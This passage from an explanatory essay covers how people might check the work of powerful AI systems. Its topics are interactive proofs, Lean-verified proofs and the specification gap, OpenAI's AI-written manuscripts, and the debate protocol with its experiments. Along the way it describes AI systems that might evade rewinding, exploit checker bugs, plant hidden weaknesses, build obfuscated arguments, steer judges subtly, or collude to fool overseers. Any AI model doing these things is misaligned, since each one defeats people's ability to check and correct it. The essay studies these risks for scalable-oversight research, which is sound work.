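Guan and colleagues tested their protocol using as the oracle a small image classifier that guessed handwritten digits from six visible pixels. The largest computation queried it about 67 million times, whereas the verifier typically queried it about 76 times. Excluding the initial reading, checking was faster than running the computation only when the computation made more than about seven million queries. For the largest computation, checking took an eighth as long.

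A classifier is a convenient substitute for human judgement because it always gives the same answer to the same question. The protocol also fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, a system could save the earlier questions on another computer and read them after being rewound. Rewinding a superintelligence would therefore require complete control of the machine it runs on, which people might not have when they most needed the protocol.

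### When the verifier makes mistakes

In these protocols the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check correctly, and people only supply judgements. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead makes the verifier a fallible person. She questions a language model about a claim that is either true or false. Each check she carries out adds evidence if the claim passes. She accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold she set in advance, and rejects it if a check fails or she runs out of rounds. The model's clarifications may help her choose the next check, but they do not count as evidence.

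Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever the model outputs. Their proof requires an upper limit, for each round, on how often a false claim passes the check and another on how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Someone has to supply these limits for every application.

Their main example is an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts by testing one requirement chosen at random. If there are 50 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them, each check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding the problem. She would need 149 checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent, so she would do better to check all 50 requirements once.

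Random checks save work when a single mistake affects many of the possible checks. Suppose a model claims that C is the product of two 100-by-100 tables of numbers, A and B. Repeating the multiplication by the usual method takes a million small multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds's test, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, uses a random list of 100 zeros and ones. The verifier multiplies B by the list, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by the list. That takes about 30,000 steps, and if C has even one error, the test detects it at least half the time. Five tests, each with a new random list, will all miss the error at most one time in 32. The sum-check protocol works for a similar reason, since a wrong total forces the prover to send a formula that is wrong almost everywhere.

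More rounds are not always better for a person. Suppose that in each round the model gives an adequate answer 98 per cent of the time and she checks it correctly 98 per cent of the time. Her chance of accepting a true claim is then at least about 82 per cent with five rounds, but that minimum falls to about 45 per cent with 20. Fatigue would probably lower it further.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, with a second language model as the verifier. For some pairs of models, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest, but for others they were not. The verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that provers defended on purpose. The researchers have not tested the theory on people, so their results don't show how reliably a tired person would carry out the checks.

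### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof is a certificate that spells out every inference so that a program can check it. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small part of Lean, its kernel, checks a proof by applying basic logical axioms to make sure there are no gaps. The kernel doesn't use a language model, and it checks a proof the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it.

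AI systems have also removed much of the labour of writing formal proofs. These proofs are usually far longer than the originals, and until recently teams of volunteers wrote them by hand. The Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) points out that mathematicians can now have AI write the Lean code. Anthropic had formalised all of Fermat's Last Theorem the week before the post, and it drew little attention.

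Checking software can have bugs, and a system trying to get a false proof accepted would have a reason to look for them. A reader of the blog reported that such bugs seem to matter only when someone deliberately exploits them. Another replied that a swarm of AI agents might do that. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis guarded against this by exporting it as inert data, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere with the checkers. They then ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

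They also had to find out what the proof assumes, because anyone can "prove" the Riemann Hypothesis in Lean by adding it as an axiom. In an archived Lean community discussion, someone who had claimed an earlier proof admitted that he hadn't fully understood part of how Lean works, and said that his rebuilt version no longer contained any added axioms or placeholders for missing steps. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of his own checks of Alpöge's proof. The unwire.hk article *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

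### The specification gap

A correct formal proof may still prove the wrong thing, because the formal statement that a computer checked may differ from the claim people care about. This difference is called the specification gap.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is a good example. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that it can. The fluid in the proof starts at rest, and a smooth outside force pushes it.

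The word "smooth" is essential. Without it, anyone could choose a flow whose speed becomes infinite after one second and calculate the force that would produce it. That force would usually become infinite too, so the result would be worthless. If the formal statement had left out this condition, Lean would have accepted a proof of the worthless version. Nobody has reported such a mistake in OpenAI's statement, but only people who understand the original problem can confirm that it includes every condition.

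Even a perfect translation of Clay's problem may not match the question a person has in mind. Clay's rules allow a proof of blow-up to use an outside force, as OpenAI's theorem does, so the theorem matches one of the official versions of the problem. But someone who asks whether the equations can break down may be thinking of a fluid with no outside force acting on it, and the theorem does not answer that question.

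OpenAI used its own model, GPT-6 Astra, to write and check the Lean version, which took 17 hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that because the company also released the code, anyone can run the check without taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned little from it.

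On 11 September the institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. After the Riemann announcement in November, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reported, citing the BBC, that people had still not verified the Navier–Stokes solution with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

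On 20 November, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up with no outside force. If they are right, they have closed the rest of the gap. But Hindustan Times reports that they did not release a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully verify the claim.

People handled the specification gap better with the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had written a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, well before Alpöge announced his proof, and specialists in Lean and number theory had examined the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes this work. The Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Someone who relies on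 their result still has to trust experts, but only about a short definition, not 17 million lines of code.

People are safest if they agree on the statement before the prover starts work. If a superintelligence supplied both the statement and the proof, it could choose a statement that looked right and was easier to prove. People would then have to find a flaw in a definition that a much more capable mind had written.

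Some claims about a proof are not part of its formal statement. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean certificate. OpenAI initially said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Such a complaint can be right even if the proof is correct, because Lean checks whether a theorem follows from its axioms, not who first had the ideas behind it.

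### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of which nobody outside the company had reviewed. An unreleased model wrote them after being given about 4,000 problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company grouped them into 372 families of results. The results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. OpenAI had consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel did not endorse the findings.

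By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to the repository figures in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of these results might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. A Lean check catches this sort of mistake, which can spread, as it did here, when a system builds new results on its own unchecked work. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

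Accounts differ on who found the sign error. OpenAI credited an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's November report credits outside experts. The answer matters for judging how well the company can check its own model's work.

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs that haven't been checked in Lean. He has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. The failed attempts might show how often the model mistakes a flawed proof for a valid one, which the number of unsolved problems alone would not.

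Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field soon after the release. He found only seven relevant, and just one had a formal verification. Mathematicians therefore have to decide which manuscripts deserve weeks of their time before knowing which are correct. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company promised to keep adding formal proofs.

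Mathematicians can sometimes confirm a claim without checking the manuscript that made it. One of the October manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, under which every zero is either a negative even number or has real part 1/2. The Lean check in November gave mathematicians very good reason to believe the claim, but they would still have to read or formalise OpenAI's manuscript to find out whether its own argument works.

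## Using one powerful system to check another

People who don't have time to read OpenAI's 722 manuscripts could ask a second AI system to look for mistakes in them. If it pointed to a line, a mathematician would only have to check that line. But she would have no more reason to trust the second system than the first, since it might invent mistakes or leave out real ones. Researchers have therefore designed contests in which each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

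### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known contest. Two equally capable systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. That system wins and the other loses. Developers would train both systems on many such debates and could afterwards ask for an answer without holding a debate every time.

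Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The places differ in many ways, but the debate has narrowed to whether the traveller can get a passport in time. Irving and colleagues compare this kind of debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but she can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

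Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose what to argue for, and they may give the same answer. The method relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, each system does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds for a particular kind of question.

### Halving a disputed sum

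A sum is a simple example of this narrowing. Eight invoices are for £12, £7, £30, £5, £9, £14, £21 and £2, which makes £100. Alice claims they come to £110, and the judge has time to read only one invoice. At each step, Alice has to say how much of her total comes from each half of the disputed invoices, and Bob says which half she got wrong.

| Disputed invoices | Alice's total | How she splits it | What Bob disputes |
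|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | £110 | £54 and £56 | The last four |
| The last four | £56 | £23 and £33 | The last two |
| The last two | £33 | £31 and £2 | The seventh invoice |
| The seventh | £31 | | The judge reads it and finds £21 |

The judge checks at each step that Alice's two figures add up to the total she is defending. Because that total is false, at least one of the two figures must be false, and Bob can point to it. The steps continue until Alice is lying about a single invoice. If she had told the truth, every figure would have been correct and Bob could not have won.

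With a million invoices, the first step leaves 500,000 in dispute and the tenth leaves fewer than 1,000. Twenty steps are enough to narrow the dispute to one invoice, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge does 20 additions and reads one invoice.

Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting prime numbers. If Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 10¹⁰⁰ and an opponent disagrees, halving the range about 333 times reduces the dispute to whether one particular number is prime, which a computer can test quickly.

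### How far debate reaches

The halving used for sums also works for long computations. Alice states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through, and Bob says whether the mistake comes before or after that point. A computer with n bits of memory can run for at most about 2ⁿ steps before it repeats itself, so about n halvings reduce the dispute to one step, which the judge checks. Debate can therefore settle any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

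The problems a judge can settle depend on how many statements she hears. With none, she can settle only the problems she could solve herself, which are those in P. One statement from Alice can serve as a certificate, which extends the judge's reach to NP. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that holds up against every possible reply, and each further exchange adds another such layer. With a polynomial number of statements, the question has the same form as whether White can force a win at chess, a form typical of problems in PSPACE.

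Shamir showed that a single prover can also convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE. The second debater helps when the computation consults an outside source, such as a lawyer, because the debate result relativizes, meaning it still holds in that case, while Shamir's does not. A debate always ends with a step that occurs in the computation itself. If that step asks the lawyer whether a certain clause is fair, the judge can ask the lawyer that exact question.

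The judge may also have to settle a point she doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8. After many exchanges, the dispute might narrow to whether something is unique, given that it is a "left adjoint" and left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of a left adjoint can still see that this follows, so she would reach the right verdict without learning what the proof was about. Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they don't claim to know whether people can reliably judge such inferences.

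### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the dispute about the invoices because he could add them up himself and knew which half was wrong. In other disputes, he may not be able to tell. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. She picks a number X and divides her claim into two parts, that N has no prime factor below X and that it has none from X up to the square root of N. Bob can quickly show that N isn't prime, so he knows that one of the two parts is false, but he doesn't know which.

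If he could always tell which part was false, he could keep halving the range and find the factor in about 1,000 steps. No published method lets an ordinary computer do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses at every step, he will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement.

Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so even reading her mind would not help Bob. He could try to win by presenting his own test for primes with a proof that it works, but Alice could reply that his proof contains a mistake that she can't find. The judge would then hear the same complaint from both sides. If a long argument had only one flaw, the judge would rarely find it by checking steps at random.

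The problem also arises outside mathematics. Around 2020, researchers who tested debate with people found that a dishonest debater could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. The honest debater often knew the right answer from long experience of similar problems, which is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) take these trials as a sign that AI systems may come to use such arguments in training.

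### Debates between systems with limited power

The PSPACE result avoids obfuscated arguments only by assuming that Bob can compute anything. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest debater who uses exponentially many.

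In one version, Alice claims that a long computation that consults human judgement along the way would usually end in "yes". At each step, she states the probability that the next bit is a 1, then she and Bob together generate a random number that decides the bit. Bob may stop her at any step to dispute her probability. The judge then asks people about that step alone, several times, to see who is right. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the verdict.

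The shared random number solves a problem Irving and colleagues had left open. When a computation involves chance, a liar who controls the chance events can make every step look plausible and still reach a very improbable result.

Bob can't get lost in this protocol because he checks small steps one at a time, but Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that people could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later compared this to a programmer who must document every line of code thoroughly enough to answer any possible criticism in advance. A blog post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, adds that the version people can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the version that AI systems can judge is short.

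The constants are also impractical. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a version in which the judge would have to ask about the disputed step roughly 20 million times, even in the most favourable case. Mathematicians often choose such constants to keep a proof simple, so a careful design might need far fewer questions.

Prover-estimator debate goes back to splitting claims into parts but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick one and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If neither of them can find a flaw, Bob wins.

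In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can give each of Alice's two parts a probability of 50 per cent. Alice can't show that either probability is too low, because she doesn't know where the factor is. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and he needs only about as much computing power as Alice has.

However, Bob can use the same tactic against honest arguments. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all of which have to be true. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9 per cent, and mistakes in different steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance of being right. Alice can hardly prove that each step's probability should have been 100 per cent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. Without a stable way to split her claim,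 Alice loses even if it is true. They consider this the safer way to err, because Bob can still defeat false claims when stability fails.

Their first preprint had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a further protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because picking one of the 66 at random gives him about a 26 per cent chance of catching her.

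If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result, and random picks would be almost useless. The protocol lets Bob show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, chosen so that Bob always has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false part. ρ is about 4 for the 66 papers and 1,000 for a claim that all 1,000 passages of a contract are acceptable.

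Checking whether one paper is correct may also require splitting that question into parts. If the debate goes through d levels of splitting, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With five levels and a ρ of 4, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repetitions would catch a lie 99 per cent of the time. That is a lot of debates, but far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion parts the full argument would have at its lowest level if every claim had 99 parts.

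Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking people questions. They call their protocol instance-optimal because this holds for each particular argument, not just the worst one. Single-prover protocols avoid such limits by using the formula behind the answers, but nobody has such a formula for human judgement.

| Protocol | What it assumes | What it guarantees | Main drawback |
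|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Both debaters have unlimited computing power | An honest debater can win on any problem in PSPACE | A debater with limited power may not find the flaw |
| Doubly efficient | Alice can write out every step in a form people can judge, and small errors in her probabilities hardly change the result | An honest debater wins with a polynomial amount of work | The argument may be too long to write out |
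| Prover-estimator | Alice can split her claim in a stable way and solve the parts | An honest Bob defeats false claims on average, with about as much work as Alice | True claims fail if no stable split exists |
| Instance-optimal | The same kind of stable split | Honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does | The number of repetitions grows exponentially with the levels of splitting |

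### Experiments with weaker judges

Irving and colleagues ran the first test on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that was shown only the pixels the debaters chose to reveal. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. The honest debater won on 88.9 per cent of the images, whereas the judge recognised only 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels. When the dishonest debater didn't have to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4 per cent of the time. Neither debater could lie about a pixel, but in a real debate they could lie about most things.

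Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters and judges. The judges chose between two answers to a difficult question about a long story that only the debaters had read. They saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story. They were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate, and 74 per cent of the time after hearing a single expert who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases.

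The following year, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy with a debate and 60 per cent without one. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76 and 48 per cent. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by picking the most convincing of several draft arguments, the judges became more accurate. This was encouraging because greater persuasiveness might have mainly helped the debaters arguing for wrong answers.

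In these studies the debaters' main advantage was that they had read the text. A superintelligence would also be better at reasoning, and debate has had weaker results when the debaters' advantage is of that kind. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which the judge and debaters saw the same information. Debate still beat listening to a single adviser assigned a side at random, but it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

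In their 2025 study *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability widens. Models of different strengths played four games in which a weaker system tries to oversee a stronger one. In the debate game, the overseer argued for the correct answer and its opponent for a wrong one. The researchers fitted curves to the results and used them to calculate how well a chain of overseers could do, with each supervising a system somewhat stronger than itself.

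The study measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger system's answers about ten times out of eleven. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in a game of hidden identities, 10.0 per cent in finding planted flaws in code and 9.4 per cent in a strategy game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. A superintelligence would presumably be much more than 400 points ahead of people.

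The studies are more consistent than they seem. A wide gap in ability between the debaters and the judge did little harm when the debaters were evenly matched, and better debaters even helped. A gap between the debaters did much more harm. Irving and colleagues had warned that if one debater is too strong, it may tell lies that the other cannot refute, and they suggested using the same model for both.

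Debaters of equal ability can still exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had one side use a rhetorical trick: planting an early impression, adding length, using jargon or committing logical fallacies. The tricks helped whether the side using them was right or wrong, moving verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points in its favour. A side was therefore about 17 points more likely to win when it used a trick than when its opponent did.

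The study probably overstates how well an average trick works, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models. None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect on its own.

The judges' accuracy is more worrying. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second, an average close to chance. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout, so the gap may exist because two of the stories were easier. Liu and colleagues had also chosen innocent suspects whom many readers found suspicious, and no group judged the stories without a debate, so the judges might have done even worse alone.

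People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, but nobody has tested this. The difference may arise because careful readers were more likely to notice the evidence.

### Honest debaters who steer the judge

A debater can also influence a judge without saying anything false. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, and wins. But she has plenty of sound evidence and chooses the pieces that suggest the owner neglected the bridge's maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also forms a view of the owner, whose conduct nobody had debated.

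Holland and colleagues study a mathematical version of this in doubly efficient debate. Alice is supposed to report the probability of each bit, but Bob and the judge have to tolerate small errors, so she can shift every figure slightly up or down depending on a hidden fact. In the most favourable case for the protocol's constants, a shift of up to about 0.04 percentage points has almost no effect on her chance of winning. The information she reveals grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift. At that size, she would need on the order of six million steps to reveal much about one yes-or-no fact, but debate is meant for computations at least that long.

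A partial remedy is to let Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps. Averaging over 10,000 steps can reveal a constant shift about 100 times smaller than checking a single step can, but it gives the judge more work. Alice could probably evade this check by shifting some figures up and others down so that the shifts average out.

The theorem is about how much information the record contains, not what a person would notice in it. No human judge would spot a shift of 0.04 points, and the hidden fact in the model is true, so the theorem doesn't show that an honest debater can make people believe something false. The bridge example is more convincing on that point, because people do draw conclusions from the evidence someone chooses to show them, but Holland and colleagues did not test it on anyone.

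### Learning what the judge will accept

Most work on debate assumes that AI systems are ahead of people because they can compute more. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think the systems' advantage is more likely to come from facts the systems have learned. No physical machine is likely to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve such a problem, but probably succeeds because it has learned what real proteins are like.

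Debate works best when the last small point in dispute is easy to check. If Alice has learned from millions of scans that a certain faint texture usually means cancer, the debate may narrow to whether that is true. The judge can't settle this by looking at the texture, and would need the scans or a trial.

Lechner and colleagues also point out that the debaters must learn what the judge will accept. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdict on each debate, never the true answer. They describe cases in which two opposing debaters could never learn to answer correctly, but two cooperating debaters would learn to after a fixed number of mistakes.

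In debate, one wrong verdict from the judge can cause many wrong answers. In ordinary machine learning, if 1 per cent of the training labels are wrong, a good method's error rate eventually approaches 1 per cent. Lechner and colleagues construct debate problems where the damage is much greater. For example, on a problem where the best learner would make ten mistakes with a perfect judge, 100 wrong verdicts can lead to roughly 1,000 mistakes. The researchers built these worst cases deliberately, and nobody knows how common they are. But if real judges are as unreliable as those who read the detective stories, even a much milder effect would be serious.

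### Collusion

The partners in Lechner and colleagues' model cooperate to find the truth because the model defines success as finding it, but real systems that shared a reward would cooperate to please the judge. Irving and colleagues considered but rejected rewarding both debaters for honesty, because nobody can measure honesty independently. The two systems could agree on a consistent story and both collect the reward.

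Making one side's win the other's loss removes that temptation within the game. If Alice lies, Bob wins by saying so, and they gain nothing over many debates by taking turns to lose. But this works only if the systems' goal is to win. Two copies of a model that shared the goal of making people believe something false could give the same answer and raise no objections. They might not need to exchange messages, since each could predict what the other would do. Irving and colleagues suggest using one model for both sides, which keeps the debaters evenly matched but also makes this kind of agreement easier. They also mention the risk that a system might break into the software that runs the debate and change the scores so that both sides always win.

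People could test for collusion by planting errors in Alice's answers and seeing whether Bob reports them. But a capable Bob might be able to tell which errors were planted, report those and stay silent about the rest.

The instance-optimal protocol offers another way to prevent collusion. In it, Bob calculates how sensitive Alice's argument is and picks parts of it at random. Ordinary software could probably do this when the rule for combining the parts is simple, leaving Alice with nobody to collude with. But two powerful systems would no longer be competing, and people would be back to checking random samples, which can miss a single error that matters.

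## Claims that resist checking, and what follows for oversight

Formal certificates and debates both reduce a claim to a small step that a person or a simple program can check. Many of the questions people would most like to ask a superintelligence have no such step, or none that anyone has found. Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have argued for years about how common these cases are, usually by asking whether checking work is easier than producing it.

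### Whether checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike thinks evaluating work is generally easier than doing it. He gave his reasons in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, which he wrote when he led alignment research at OpenAI. The plan was to build AI systems that do most alignment research, while people evaluate the results. He points out that football fans can see who is winning although few of them could play at that level, and that comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one. He also argues that companies could hardly manage their staff if judging an employee's work took as long as doing it.

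His best figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Reviewing committees still agree 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each picked a quarter at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, mostly about rejections. Agreement also doesn't show that the accepted papers were right, since reviewers with the same training may miss the same mistakes.

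Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, goes further than Leike. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that in research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

The halting problem is a counterexample to the claim that checking work is easier than producing it, because anyone can write a program that halts but no general method can determine whether any given program will. This matters less for oversight, since an overseer only has to check the work she accepts. If she asked for a program that halts and received one she couldn't follow, she could send it back and ask for a simpler one. Even if Yampolskiy is right that people could never follow an accurate explanation of some decisions, they could still reject those decisions.

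But she can only send work back if she notices that she hasn't really checked it, and John Wentworth thinks people often don't notice. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he considers things in his house, such as a desk, a fridge and a water bottle. He expects that if he researched any one of them properly, he would usually find a flaw he had never thought to look for and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He argues that people who hand alignment research over to AI systems will have the same trouble, because they don't know what to pay attention to. He gives Christiano's view almost no chance of being right, but he thinks there is a real chance that handing over most alignment work would succeed anyway.

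Wentworth's fridge presumably still keeps his food cold. A buyer needs a fridge that is worth its price, not the best one possible, and one of his readers replied that when he looks into popular products he mostly discovers good features he hadn't known about. So the household examples show that buyers miss flaws, but not that they miss serious ones. (Another reader found it funny that so many clever people couldn't agree on whether questions usually have answers that are easy to check. That is probably a point in Wentworth's favour.)

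The examples would be more worrying if the manufacturer were trying to hide something. Leike accepts this and warns that work by someone who wants to fool the evaluator may be a lot harder to evaluate. He describes an AI system that plants a hidden weakness in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train that model. A reviewer who didn't know this was possible would read the training code and miss the flaw.

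Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most pessimistic of the four. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* discusses pivotal acts, which are actions large enough to end the danger from unsafe AI. He argues that no AI system will produce a plan for one that people could check and then safely use. In his view, the plan would have to rely on facts people don't know, so they couldn't work out what it would do. If people could foresee all the effects of a system's plan, he says, the system would have to be much weaker than humans in that field.

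Foreseeing all the effects is too strict a standard. Engineers approve a new bridge without foreseeing its every effect, after confirming a few properties such as the load it can bear. But they know which properties matter because they know how bridges fail. Yudkowsky's argument still works if people wouldn't know which properties matter in a superintelligence's plans.

### A theorem, a drug and a research plan

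Leike and Christiano are right about theorems. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Today a computer proof checker would reject Kempe's argument, even if he had hidden the mistake on purpose. Wentworth objects that if he outsourced part of an app, telling a checking program exactly what the code should do would take at least as much work as writing the code. For a theorem, this objection applies only to the statement, and most theorems are much shorter to state than most apps are to specify.

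A drug is also easier to check than to find. Chemists often estimate that around 10⁶⁰ small molecules could in principle be drugs, whereas testing one takes some years and a few thousand patients. The test is much better at showing that a drug works than that it is safe. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that it will kill no one in a trial of 3,000 patients. If ten million people then take the drug, it will kill about 1,000. A system with harmful goals could also choose a molecule whose ill effects appear only after the trial ends.

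Suppose the system proposes a research plan for training its successor so that people can still control it. Reviewers can check the budget, the references and whether each step seems sensible, but the plan could pass all these checks and still fail. Even carrying it out may reveal little. In Wentworth's example, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and it fails. Even afterwards, the worker who built the backup connector can't tell whether he did his job properly.

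Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because his claim is about plans that could end the danger from unsafe AI, and a theorem or a drug is unlikely to do that. Christiano replies that no single act has to be pivotal. AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating convincingly how dangerous an unsafe system would be. People might be able to check most of these one at a time, but they would still have to work out whether a hundred contributions that each passed inspection were safe in combination, which is closer to judging a plan than judging a theorem.

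### Plans that nobody would recognise as good

Yudkowsky's argument relies on what he calls strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent has this property in some area if it knows facts that people don't and can use them to make plans that people wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. The entry *Cognitive uncontainability* on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, gives the example of people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't see why a sketch of an air conditioner was a good answer, because it depends on facts they don't know, such as that a gas gets hotter when compressed and colder when it expands.

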